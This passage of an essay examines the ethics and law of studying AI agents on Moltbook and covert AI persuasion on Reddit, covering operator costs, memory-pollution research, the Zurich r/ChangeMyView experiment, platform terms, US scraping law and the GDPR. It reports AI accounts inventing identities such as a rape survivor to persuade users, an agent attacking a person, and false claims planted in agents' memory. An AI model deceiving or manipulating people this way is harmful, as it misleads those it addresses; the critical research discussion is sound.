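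Suppose a session holds 100,000 tokens and the model provider again charges $3 per million. Replying to a post might take four calls: to open the thread, send the comment, solve the arithmetic puzzle Moltbook requires before a comment appears, and check that the answer went through. Those calls process 400,000 tokens, which costs $1.20, or about 12 cents if the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has processed recently. If 500 agents reply, their operators pay between $60 and $600 for someone else's experiment. Operators also pay when their agents read the post but don't reply, since a 1,000-token post that remains in the session for 200 more calls adds 200,000 tokens, or up to 60 cents. The price and session length are assumptions, and an operator with a cheap model would pay far less.

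The effect on an agent's memory can be more serious. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent reads false information during a heartbeat and its operator later asks for advice on the same subject. The agent could still have the false information at that point because heartbeats shared the operator's session.

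The team tested advice on software, investments and academic references. In the worst condition, agents followed the false claim 61% of the time. When agents saved their notes in the ordinary way, the claim reached long-term memory up to 91% of the time and influenced up to 76% of answers in later sessions. None of this required hidden instructions. Agents were most easily misled when other accounts seemed to agree with the claim. These figures come from one family of models and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A later update removed some heartbeat material from the session, so today's rates could be much lower.

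An agent can also lose track of where a saved claim came from. It then states the claim as fact, and the operator, who never saw the post, has little reason to doubt it. A researcher who posts an invented fact to see how far it spreads could therefore influence a decision in an operator's work weeks later, even after deleting the post, because the saved copies would remain.

### Interventions on sites built for agents

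One of the mildest interventions so far was a single job application on RentAHuman, a marketplace opened in February 2026 where agents can hire people for tasks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. To find out what workers experience, one of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following a public Instagram page, followed the page, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. Both researchers work independently of any institution, so no ethics board reviewed the study.

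The probe probably harmed nobody. But Mehta and Deshkumar class paid following as social media manipulation, so one of them engaged, on a tiny scale, in the manipulation their paper warns about. Applying for a task outside the abusive categories would have avoided this. They also learned little from the probe. They treat the lack of a response as evidence that some posters get free work by never accepting people who have already done the task. But by their own figures, workers had filled at most 2 or 3% of the advertised places, so most applications failed whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

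Wilson and colleagues intervened on a much larger scale by releasing thirteen of their own OpenClaw agents onto Moltbook for a week. Every 20 minutes, a timer prompted each agent to answer comments on its posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three of them, and vote, follow or post if it chose to. Each agent ran about 400 sessions. If every session had gone as planned, the agents would have left 15,600 comments on other accounts' posts, though rate limits and failed puzzles must have reduced that number. If one comment in ten drew a reply, other operators would have paid roughly $190 to $1,900 on the assumptions above.

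The agents differed in persona, model or operating rules, and the team measured how they wrote. An agent with an explanatory persona averaged 261 words per post or comment, while one instructed to speak rarely averaged 9. This mostly shows that agents follow their persona files. The differences between models are harder to interpret because each condition had only one agent, so the team couldn't tell how much two identical agents would have differed. The timed prompts also differed. The control agent's prompt was to engage according to its persona file, while the prompt for the four agents with other models was only to engage with the platform, so a difference from the control could come from the model or the prompt.

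The data could also help estimate an error rate for Li's timing test because, apart from occasional manual restarts, the team knew when each agent woke up and that no person had dictated its posts. Thirteen agents are too few for this estimate, but several teams could pool their records.

Researchers who release an agent are also its operators and are responsible for what it does. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun called it a social experiment too, and the person it attacked had never agreed to take part. Partly because of that case, Wilson and colleagues tried to stop their agents from editing their own persona files. Their impact statement discusses bot farming and people's tendency to see agents as human, but not the operators whose agents received the comments. It also mentions Moltbook's policy of one agent per person, which is hard to reconcile with a team of five running thirteen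 agents.

Failure-First, an AI safety research project, told Moltbook's agents what it was doing. In February 2026, it published eight posts under an account that identified itself as belonging to safety researchers. The posts belonged to four experiments, which tested:

- whether agents respond differently to the same argument in philosophical, technical or narrative form
- whether the same post gets different responses in different communities
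- whether explaining a manipulation technique makes agents more resistant to it
- whether a newly coined term spreads

According to the project, none of the posts contained an actual attack. Its status page, Failure-First's *Moltbook*, still marked the experiments as active in June 2026 and reported no results. The page gives the total as four experiments but lists five. A follow-up study of long-term changes in agents' language was still at the design stage.

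Eight posts were unlikely to produce clear results because attention on Moltbook is very uneven. Under the power law that De Marzo and colleagues found for comments, one of two equally appealing posts would get at least twice as many comments as the other about 43% of the time (the chance of at least a k-fold difference is about k^−1.22). With three equally appealing posts, as in the framing experiment, the most popular would get at least twice as many comments as the least popular about 67% of the time. Failure-First would have needed many more posts to detect an effect of framing, and those posts would have reached many more agents.

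The project also acknowledges that reading about manipulation might weaken agents' safeguards instead of strengthening them. In that case, the experiment would have made strangers' assistants less safe. Labelling the posts doesn't remove this risk, because most operators never see the label. The project could have tested the idea on its own agents first.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

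The best-known covert experiment with AI accounts took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post arguments there without telling anyone.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft, describes the procedure. The software skipped posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. It generated 16 possible replies to each and had a language model choose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

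| Condition | What the model used | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | the post and the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | the post, with a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | (for comparison) | 2.7% | 2–3% |

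For the personalised replies, another language model inferred the poster's characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's prompt, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

This profiling was one of the most invasive parts of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference. The team had 478 posts in total, but would have needed about 15,600 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

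The comparison with human commenters has problems too. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded posts that later disappeared, leaving 478. If people who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas, excluding those posts inflates the results. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the overall rate from about 15% to 6.6%, assuming the three groups were equal in size. That is still more than twice the human rate, though a fair comparison would treat human comments on deleted posts the same way. The human average also includes careless comments, but these can't explain the whole difference, because the draft puts the personalised replies in the 98th percentile even among experienced users who had earned many deltas.

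According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. However, Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the team started with 34 accounts and within two weeks lost 21 to shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The experiment therefore shows that some AI accounts can go unnoticed by users, although the platform blocked most of these accounts.

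### Approval, disclosure and sanctions

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the committee had called it exceptionally challenging and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and later apologised for it.

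The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. An account in the AI Incident Database describes more than a month of exchanges before the moderators informed the community in late April. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked.

The researchers argued that the experiment could work only if people didn't know about it. Volunteers who know that someone may be trying to persuade them behave differently, and a real manipulator wouldn't warn them. The researchers also considered their 10 to 15 daily comments negligible on a forum that received about 7,000 a day. The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important.

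The argument about awareness has some force, because a study of covert persuasion is much less realistic if everyone knows about it. But it justifies keeping the study secret only from the people posting. The team could have approached the moderators in confidence, just as the researchers who sent faulty Linux patches could have approached senior developers. They should not have been deterred from asking because a refusal was likely. The comparison with 7,000 comments a day is also irrelevant to someone who shared a sincere opinion and got a reply from one of the study's accounts posing as a rape survivor.

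Checking comments individually also couldn't prevent harm to the community as a whole. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Cornell University researcher Sara Gilbert, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university formally warned the principal investigator, and its ethics committee promised to review future experiments more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers decided not to publish, but the draft was already circulating, and Retraction Watch kept a copy online, so anyone can still cite the results.

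### What the AI accounts wrote

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. The model labeled 42.9% as claiming a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, and 64.7% as appealing to the writer's own experience. The comments were themselves written by a language model, which has no such experience, so if the labels are right, nearly two thirds of the comments contained something invented about the writer. The labels may contain errors, since Jaidka and Ahmed checked only 100 of the identity labels by hand.

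The AI accounts' persuasion rates may partly reflect these invented credentials instead of better reasoning. Human commenters can lie too, but most probably draw only on their own experience, while the AI accounts could claim whatever background suited the argument. A team could have tested the effect of invented credentials by forbidding false identities in one condition, which would also have made that condition less deceptive. The archived comments aren't labeled by condition, so reanalysis can't fully answer the question.

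Jaidka and Ahmed considered their study exempt from ethics review because the posts were non-human and contained no identifying information about people. Several Moltbook papers make a similar argument, and it has the same weakness here. The comments were replies to particular users, and 46.1% mentioned someone's identity, sometimes the poster's own.

### A lower-risk experiment on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) took far more precautions in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They had ethics approval from the London School of Economics and registered their hypotheses in advance. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave Reddit users awards worth $1 for ordinary posts and comments. Some awards came from an account that called itself a bot and others from one that looked human. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or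 moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

The study covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received no award. The team avoided forums about politics, mental health and self-help, then used a word list and GPT-4 to screen out other sensitive posts.

The awards didn't make people more active. Recipients of a lottery award from the bot wrote less than the control group over the next 12 hours (p = 0.009 for total words), but this may well be chance. The team had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00625 to be significant, even if the correction covered only total words. Recipients were more likely to reply to the account that looked human.

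The experiment still involved some deception, because the team assigned the compliments at random and only the lottery message gave the real reason for the award. Recipients hadn't agreed to take part, and nine days later the team downloaded their activity histories. But an undeserved compliment is unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers also paid for the awards themselves, whereas in an experiment on Moltbook the recipients' operators pay for every reply.

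The low risk also limited what the team could learn, because one line of praise is a weak attempt at influence. As Oda and colleagues acknowledge, the lack of an effect is little evidence about longer conversations. Their use of a labelled bot as one condition is still worth copying. The Zurich team could have sought permission to compare labelled and unlabelled accounts, which would have shown how much their results depended on secrecy.

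### When either side may be a person or a machine

Jaidka and Ahmed note that members of r/ChangeMyView questioned whether the Zurich team could verify that it had been arguing with people. If a tenth of the posters were bots that awarded deltas half the time, they would account for 5 of the 18 percentage points in the personalised condition, and the rate among people would be 14.4%. Both assumptions are invented, but the team would have needed real figures to rule out such an effect.

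On RentAHuman, the label that should show whether a poster is a human or an agent is nearly useless. The label was "human" for 300 of the 303 posters, including those behind all 99 tasks that arrived through channels meant for software. Moltbook has the opposite problem. A person can post as an agent, so a researcher who insults what looks like an agent to see how it reacts may be insulting a person.

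When assessing harm, researchers should assume that a person will read the message, but they shouldn't assume this when interpreting results. Researchers studying persuasion should estimate how many recipients might have been machines, and those studying agents should estimate how many replies might have come from people. If the conclusion changes within the plausible range of these estimates, the experiment is inconclusive.

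### Alternatives to covert experiments

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like these with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Researchers who run such a trial must show that no other method would give equivalent results, use the lowest dose that works, and prevent the infection from spreading to outsiders. By these standards, the profiling in Zurich was hard to justify, because the team could have compared personalised and generic arguments on volunteers. Preventing spread would be especially difficult on Moltbook, where agents can repeat what they read to thousands of others.

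The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them beforehand. With the moderators' permission, a team could post labelled AI arguments and measure how often these change people's minds, but not how people respond when they don't know AI is involved. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly.

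A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested a compromise based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. Researchers could ask members whether they would accept deceptive experiments in general, without saying when one would take place. This would preserve some of the surprise, though members might become more suspicious. A majority vote in favor also wouldn't mean that those who objected had consented.

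Permission is harder to obtain on Moltbook. Its communities have owners and moderators, but many of these are agents, and an agent's approval doesn't mean its operator approves. Meta could approve a harmless experiment, such as changing the order of posts, but not one that could affect operators' private work.

Researchers could recruit an opt-in panel of operators who agree to let their agents take part in experiments at unannounced times. Operators could set a spending limit, have the researchers cover their costs and keep the agent's Moltbook memory separate from its other work. The interview guide for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* includes a question about whether operators set up their agents differently for Moltbook than for other uses. Researchers should ask panel members this before an experiment begins, because the risk to private work depends on the setup.

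Researchers could use a panel to learn things that public data doesn't show, such as which posts an operator requested and what an agent still remembers a month later. But at the pace and response rate of the Chicago survey, recruiting a panel of 500 would take about 2,700 invitations and six months, and fewer people would probably agree to an experiment than to a survey. With 250 agents in each of two groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12.5 percentage points. They still couldn't generalise the results to operators who refuse to take part.

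Posting publicly would expose agents outside the panel too. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how studies of people can avoid this problem by using browser extensions that change what a user sees without altering the platform for anyone else. Operators in a panel could install similar software between their agents and Moltbook. For example, it could randomly raise or lower the vote counts each agent sees on its own posts, to test whether approval changes what agents write. The agents would still post in public, so this method isn't suitable for testing false or harmful information.

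Zhang and colleagues studied false memories in a private copy of Moltbook to avoid exposing real agents to manipulated posts. The copy also excluded the live site's constant activity, which would have made it hard to tell what had caused a change. They could vary one feature of a post at a time and examine each agent's memory afterwards. This let them show that a false claim can travel from a post into private advice, and identify which conditions make that more likely.

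A replica can't show how often this happens to real operators. Zhang and colleagues used five personas they had written themselves and a single family of models, and they acknowledge that the copy couldn't fully reproduce the live site's moderation or changing social life. Its agents also lacked months of conversations with real operators, and that history might make a false claim easier to correct or simply bury it. For a dangerous manipulation, this loss of realism is worth accepting. Researchers could then look for signs of the same effect on the live site without causing it.

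OpenAI used another kind of closed test to study persuasion, working with a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView's discussions instead of posting on the forum. Researchers can compare arguments this way, but they can't tell whether the new arguments would have changed the original posters' minds, because the posters never read them.

Debriefing people, or telling them about an experiment afterwards, lets them correct false beliefs, ask questions and withdraw their data. Sen and colleagues point out that this is difficult in large or anonymous online studies. Some people will have left, and those who reply may be the angriest or the most interested, so their reactions are a poor measure of what everyone else thinks.

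Debriefing agents is even less reliable than debriefing people. A researcher can publish a correction, but an agent that saved the false claim may never read it, or may save both and later retrieve only the claim. The researcher therefore needs to contact the operator and provide the original post's exact text, its date and instructions for finding the claim in the agent's memory. Deleting the memory won't undo any decision the operator has already made on the agent's advice.

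## Platform terms and the law on collecting agent data

Researchers often defend collecting agents' posts by pointing out that anyone could have done the same. In their one-sentence ethics statement, for example, Zerhoudi and colleagues say that all their data came through public API endpoints. That suggests Moltbook allowed the collection, but it doesn't settle whether breaking a platform's terms is unlawful, whether data protection law applies, or whether the study was ethical.

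Whether a study follows a platform's terms does not determine whether it is legal or harmful. For example, a European team could obey every platform rule and still break the law by publishing operators' usernames. An American team could break a platform's terms without committing a crime or harming anyone.

### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

Moltbook started with five short rules. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that these rules made agents responsible for the content they posted and left operators to monitor and manage them. Longer terms replaced the rules a few days after Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook. DigitalToday dates Business Insider's report of the change to 16 March.

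Under the new terms, agents have no legal standing, and users agree that "you are solely responsible for your AI agents". AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* quotes further wording that applies this even to agents acting autonomously. An agent can't pay damages or appear in court, so the January rule left it unclear who would be responsible for a harmful post. The March terms make the operator responsible even for posts they never saw, so the terms are not evidence of who wrote a post. Researchers who release their own agents onto the site, as Wilson and colleagues did, take on the same responsibility.

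News coverage of the new terms focused on liability, a minimum age of 13 and a warning that agents' posts may be inaccurate, and didn't mention scraping or research. Researchers should read the current terms before crawling and keep a dated copy. A dataset that runs from January to October, like De Marzo and colleagues', falls under at least two sets of terms. Moltbook may not stay as open as it was at launch, since Meta's terms for its other platforms ban automated data collection.

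A January version of Moltbook's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which survives on a mirror site, listed agents' posts, comments and votes among the information that operators provide. Moltbook therefore treated agents' content as data from their operators, while several research teams said the same content involved no people. The policy also stated that operators' X usernames would appear on their agents' profiles, but it didn't mention research.

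Accepting terms like these isn't informed consent to a study. People who give informed consent know who is studying them, why, and what could go wrong, and they can refuse without losing anything else. The operators of Moltbook agents had an agreement with a company about how a service would run, and the researchers weren't part of it. An operator who didn't want to be studied could only leave the site. The policy gave operators reason to expect that visitors would see which agent belonged to whom, but not that someone would use that information to estimate the operators' politics.

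### X's rules on matching its users to other data

Linkage studies also depend on X, which restricts what researchers can do with data from its API. The main rules are in X's *Restricted use cases* and *Privacy and control are essential*.

| What a researcher might want to do | X's rule |
|---|---|
| Match an X account to an agent | get the person's opt-in consent, or use only public information that they would reasonably expect someone to use for that purpose |
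| Infer an operator's politics, health or money troubles | forbidden, apart from aggregate analysis that stores no personal data |
| Publish a file of operators' X posts and profiles | forbidden, but academics can share any number of post and user IDs for non-commercial research |
| Keep a post that its author has deleted | delete it as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request |
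| Send operators automated messages | get their explicit consent first |

Luo and colleagues collected operators' posts through X's official API, so they had to follow its rules. Whether they complied when they matched operators to agents depends on what operators expected. The link was public, because operators had announced their agents on X and Moltbook displayed their usernames. But X also considers the purpose of the link, and tells developers not to make a connection that would surprise the user. Operators posted the announcements to prove they owned their agents, and many would probably be surprised to learn that researchers had used them to compare 43 features of their writing with their agent's. Still, I think an aggregate comparison of topics or punctuation is defensible, since it reveals nothing about any one person.

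The political scores the team got from a language model are much harder to reconcile with the rules. The published results were aggregate, but the team needed a separate score for every operator to calculate a correlation. Even if it had replaced the usernames with random numbers before scoring, anyone with the file could have found an account by searching for the text of a post.

The rule on messages makes it hard to ask operators for consent. For most of the agents that the Chicago researchers looked up, a direct message on X was the only way to reach the operator. Automating those messages would break a rule meant to protect the same users whose consent the team wants. Writing to each operator individually would comply with the rule, but it limits how many a team can ask.

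Sharing only post IDs is a useful safeguard because other researchers have to download the posts again and won't receive any that their authors have deleted. But it doesn't hide who the operators are if the file also names their agents.

These rules apply to people who use X's developer platform. Gautam and colleagues got the X handles in their archive from Moltbook's API, so X's agreement may not cover them. European data protection law, however, covers a username regardless of which company supplied it.

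### When is breaking a website's terms illegal in the United States?

The main US federal law on collecting agent data is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as either, a researcher could be prosecuted for scraping a public page against the site's terms.

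In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited, but they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In 2020, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way wouldn't violate the CFAA, so the judge didn't have to decide whether prosecuting the researchers would violate their right to free speech, as they had also argued. The ruling came from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts.

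A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate or whether a written policy can too.

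Scraping can be legal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and still breach a contract, as *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn ordered it to stop, and hiQ sued. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the CFAA, because viewing them requires no authorization. Later that year, the trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

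Chen also decided *Meta v. Bright Data*, in January 2024. Bright Data, an Israeli company, collects web data on a large scale, and Meta had once been one of its customers. *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Meta told it in December 2022 to stop scraping. Bright Data closed its Facebook and Instagram accounts and ended its contracts, but Meta maintained that the terms still applied. One of Meta's arguments, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, was that anyone who visits Facebook uses its physical infrastructure. (The law firm isn't a neutral source, since it filed the hiQ case.)

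Chen ruled for Bright Data. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* quotes his conclusion that Meta's terms do not prohibit scraping public data "while logged off". Walker's *Bright Data v Meta 2026* reports that Meta then dropped its remaining claim and gave up its right to appeal. That ended the dispute before an appeals court could review Chen's reasoning. Because Chen was interpreting the wording of one contract, a company could try to avoid the same result by rewriting its terms.

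For Moltbook, then, much depends on whether a researcher has an account. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from public pages without logging in. If Meta objected to a similar crawl today, Chen's reasoning would probably help the researchers, provided Moltbook's terms resemble Facebook's. A team that registered an agent to get an API key would have accepted the terms, so its position would be weaker and closer to hiQ's.

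None of these decisions clearly protects someone who downloads data that a site has exposed by mistake. Anyone who knew where to look could briefly access Moltbook's private conversations, but no public page displayed them. A court could decide that such access was unauthorized even though the site's security had failed.

### How European law treats public posts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, even when that information is public. The law applies to organisations in the European Economic Area and to some outside it that monitor people there. Gautam and colleagues work in Oslo, and Brach and colleagues in Slovakia, Italy and Denmark, so both teams have to comply.

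Research can involve personal data even when it has no human participants. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, had no human participants and no ethics review. But domain names can belong to private individuals, so the study applied the GDPR's research safeguards. It kept only domain names and name servers from a public list of Slovak domains, and pseudonymised the data it released. An agent's post about its operator's job or family reveals much more about a person than a domain name does.

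The most relevant guidance is *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft in April and took comments until 25 June, so details could change.

Under the GDPR, researchers need a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. A university can often rely on a law that gives it the task of doing research in the public interest. Other researchers can rely on legitimate interest, which requires weighing the value of the study against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people whose data they use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says genuine research can carry significant weight here.

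The draft lists six signs of genuine research:

- a systematic method
- adherence to the field's ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

A project that lacks some of these signs of legitimate research can still qualify, but its researchers have to justify it. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026), written for American ethics boards, points out that the draft counts ethics review as one of these signs but does not always require it. Teams that skipped review because they believed their data involved no people therefore gave up useful evidence that European law should treat their work as research.

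The EDPB also distinguishes consent to the use of personal data from consent to take part in a study, and ethical rules or other laws may require the second kind. A European team could lawfully analyse an operator's data without consent and still have an ethical duty to ask the operator's consent to take part. An operator's signature on a study's consent form doesn't automatically give the team a legal basis under the GDPR.

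### Did the operator make the illness public?

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, whether researchers collect it or infer it. Scores like the ones Luo and colleagues gave operators would count, even though they were a model's estimates from ordinary posts. Researchers can't use such data unless an exception applies, such as the one for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

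The EDPB sets a high threshold for this. The person must have intended to make that particular information public and taken a clear step to do so. A video blogger who talks about their own illness has probably met it, but someone whose illness is revealed in a photograph posted by a friend hasn't.

An agent's post about its operator's illness falls between these examples. The agent isn't a third party in the way a friend is, because the operator set it up and connected it to a public site. But deciding to let an agent publish something doesn't amount to deciding to publish one's medical history. If the agent wrote the post during a heartbeat and the operator never saw it, I don't think the exception applies. If the operator dictated the post, the exception almost certainly applies.

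Whether researchers can legally use a post can therefore depend on who was responsible for it, which they usually can't establish. A team studying health disclosures would be safer relying on a different exception, such as the operator's explicit consent or a national law that permits research on sensitive data.

### Telling operators about a study

Researchers who get someone's personal data from another source normally have to inform that person. The EDPB also applies this rule to data that researchers generate, such as a psychological diagnosis based on information a participant provided. The rule would also cover a political score that researchers generate.

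Researchers don't have to contact people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, for example because there are very many of them or their contact details are hard to find. They can't use this exception if they could easily get most of the contact details. Even when the exception applies, they should publish a notice where those people are likely to see it.

The EDPB gave two examples in separate draft guidelines from July on scraping data for generative AI. The guidelines cover private AI developers, so they apply to academic studies only by analogy. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), a developer that uses two years of discussions by 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses attached, should inform each of them, but a developer that uses 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers doesn't have to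 inform each person.

A study like Luo and colleagues' would be closer to the first case, since its data were recent and included an X handle for each of about 10,000 people. But X's rule on automated messages makes a handle harder to use than an email address. A European team could reasonably argue that writing to everyone by hand would take disproportionate effort, but it couldn't argue that about writing to a dozen operators whose agents it wanted to quote.

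A separate exception covers covert studies that would fail if people knew about them. The EDPB accepts it only where secrecy is strictly necessary, and expects safeguards such as ethics review. Researchers must also publish general information about the study or tell people individually once secrecy is no longer needed. Researchers who experiment on other people's agents would therefore be expected to provide something close to debriefing.

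### Public archives of agents' posts

The archives raise a more serious problem than most of the analyses based on them. The EDPB allows researchers to use directly identifying data only when it is strictly necessary, and considers publishing such data appropriate mainly for public figures or people who have agreed. Gautam and colleagues publish owners' X handles with the full text of posts under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the files for almost any purpose. Their stated aims include studying communication between agents and attempts to manipulate them, and neither requires identifying the owners to everyone who downloads the archive. Replacing each handle with a random code would still let researchers see which agents share an owner.

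Brach and colleagues did more to protect people. They ran a program over the text to find personal details, with added rules for passwords, access keys and the word lists that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. It masked something in 0.47% of text fields. But such software works best on details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and can easily miss a sentence about an operator's divorce. The team also kept agents' names, which lead to profiles that have displayed their owners' usernames. They accurately warn users that the data aren't guaranteed to be anonymous, so the GDPR probably still applies to anyone in Europe who downloads them.

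Operators who want something removed would have to approach each team separately. Moltbook's January policy offered European users a right to erasure, but only for data Moltbook itself held. Researchers can refuse an erasure request if complying would seriously impair their study, but removing one operator's posts from a collection of millions rarely would. Developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, however, as the EDPB's July draft notes. Brach and colleagues trained models on Moltbook's text to see how it would affect them, and then released those models.

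### Can researchers demand access?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a right to data from very large online platforms to study risks to society in the EU. A platform is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. People who only read a site count as users, so the number of agents on Moltbook doesn't settle whether it qualifies. But the site has been shrinking since February and is very unlikely to have anywhere near that many readers in the EU. The European Commission designates each service separately, so Moltbook doesn't qualify just because Meta owns it and Facebook and Instagram are designated.

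X is also on the list, so the Act could help researchers get the X data for a linkage study. X bans scraping outside its API but mentions special provisions for research under the Act. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers would still have to connect their study to a risk in the EU. Agents that leak private information could qualify as a risk to people's rights, but the leaks happen on Moltbook, so a demand for data from X is harder to justify.

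### Should researchers ever break a platform's terms?

The researchers in the Sandvig case had a strong argument for breaking terms of service. A company that discriminates has little reason to let anyone test for it, and if researchers always obeyed the terms, it could block their investigations by adding a sentence that forbids them. Terms are also private contracts that the company writes alone and can change within days, as Meta did with Moltbook's. Under the Menlo Report's principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should take legal obligations seriously, but a contract clause doesn't have the same moral weight as a law.

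One argument for following platform terms is that researchers are poor judges of how important their own work is. The Zurich team thought its findings justified breaking a forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but the forum's members disagreed. Terms can also shape what users expect. Under the EDPB's July draft, users can reasonably expect a developer to use their posts for AI development if the site allows scraping and tells them so, but not if it blocks scraping and rules out AI development. A European researcher who ignores a ban on scraping may therefore weaken their own legal position. Platforms may also respond to violations by restricting access for everyone, including researchers who followed the rules.

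I find it more useful to ask whom a particular term protects. X's ban on inferring people's politics protects its users, and a researcher who breaks it puts them at risk for the sake of a paper. X also bars developers from using its API to count its active users, and lets them analyse spam only as its rules permit. Those restrictions mainly protect the company from scrutiny, so a researcher would have a much better case for breaking them to show that X was understating its spam. Many terms do both, such as a ban on scraping, which protects users' privacy and also hides the company's failures. Whether to break such a term has to depend on what the researcher collects and who could be hurt.

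Even researchers with a good case for breaking a platform's terms should first check whether a permitted method would answer their question. They should get an independent review before they start, and avoid putting the rule-breaking account in a student's name, since the account holder may face legal threats.

### How permission affects what gets published

Researchers who work only with a platform's permission avoid these risks, but the platform then influences which studies get done. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe collaborations between platforms and academics as rare and highly selective, while platforms rarely disclose the experiments they run themselves.

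Suppose 40 teams ask a platform for data, and half of them would find something embarrassing. If the platform helps 15 of the 20 harmless projects and 5 of the 20 embarrassing ones, 75% of the resulting papers will reflect well on it, compared with 50% if it had helped every team. Even if every paper is accurate, the literature as a whole will mislead readers. The numbers are invented, but a platform needs only a rough idea of what each team might find to create this bias, even if nobody suppresses a result.

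Meta's work with outside academics on the 2020 US election shows that a study done with the platform's permission can still be good. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he thought it was a poor model for future projects because the researchers had "independence by permission".

Platforms can also discourage publication by suing over research that has already been published. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the organisation published reports about hate speech on the site, and accused it of scraping in breach of the site's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the organisation for what it had said. A small research team might not have been able to afford a defence for that long.

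Researchers studying Moltbook have largely avoided this problem so far because the site was easy to crawl. They could publish findings about spam, fake activity and leaked personal information without asking the company for help. If Meta closes the API or requires approval to use it, the existing archives will become more valuable as an independent record, and it will be harder to persuade the teams that hold them to remove anything.
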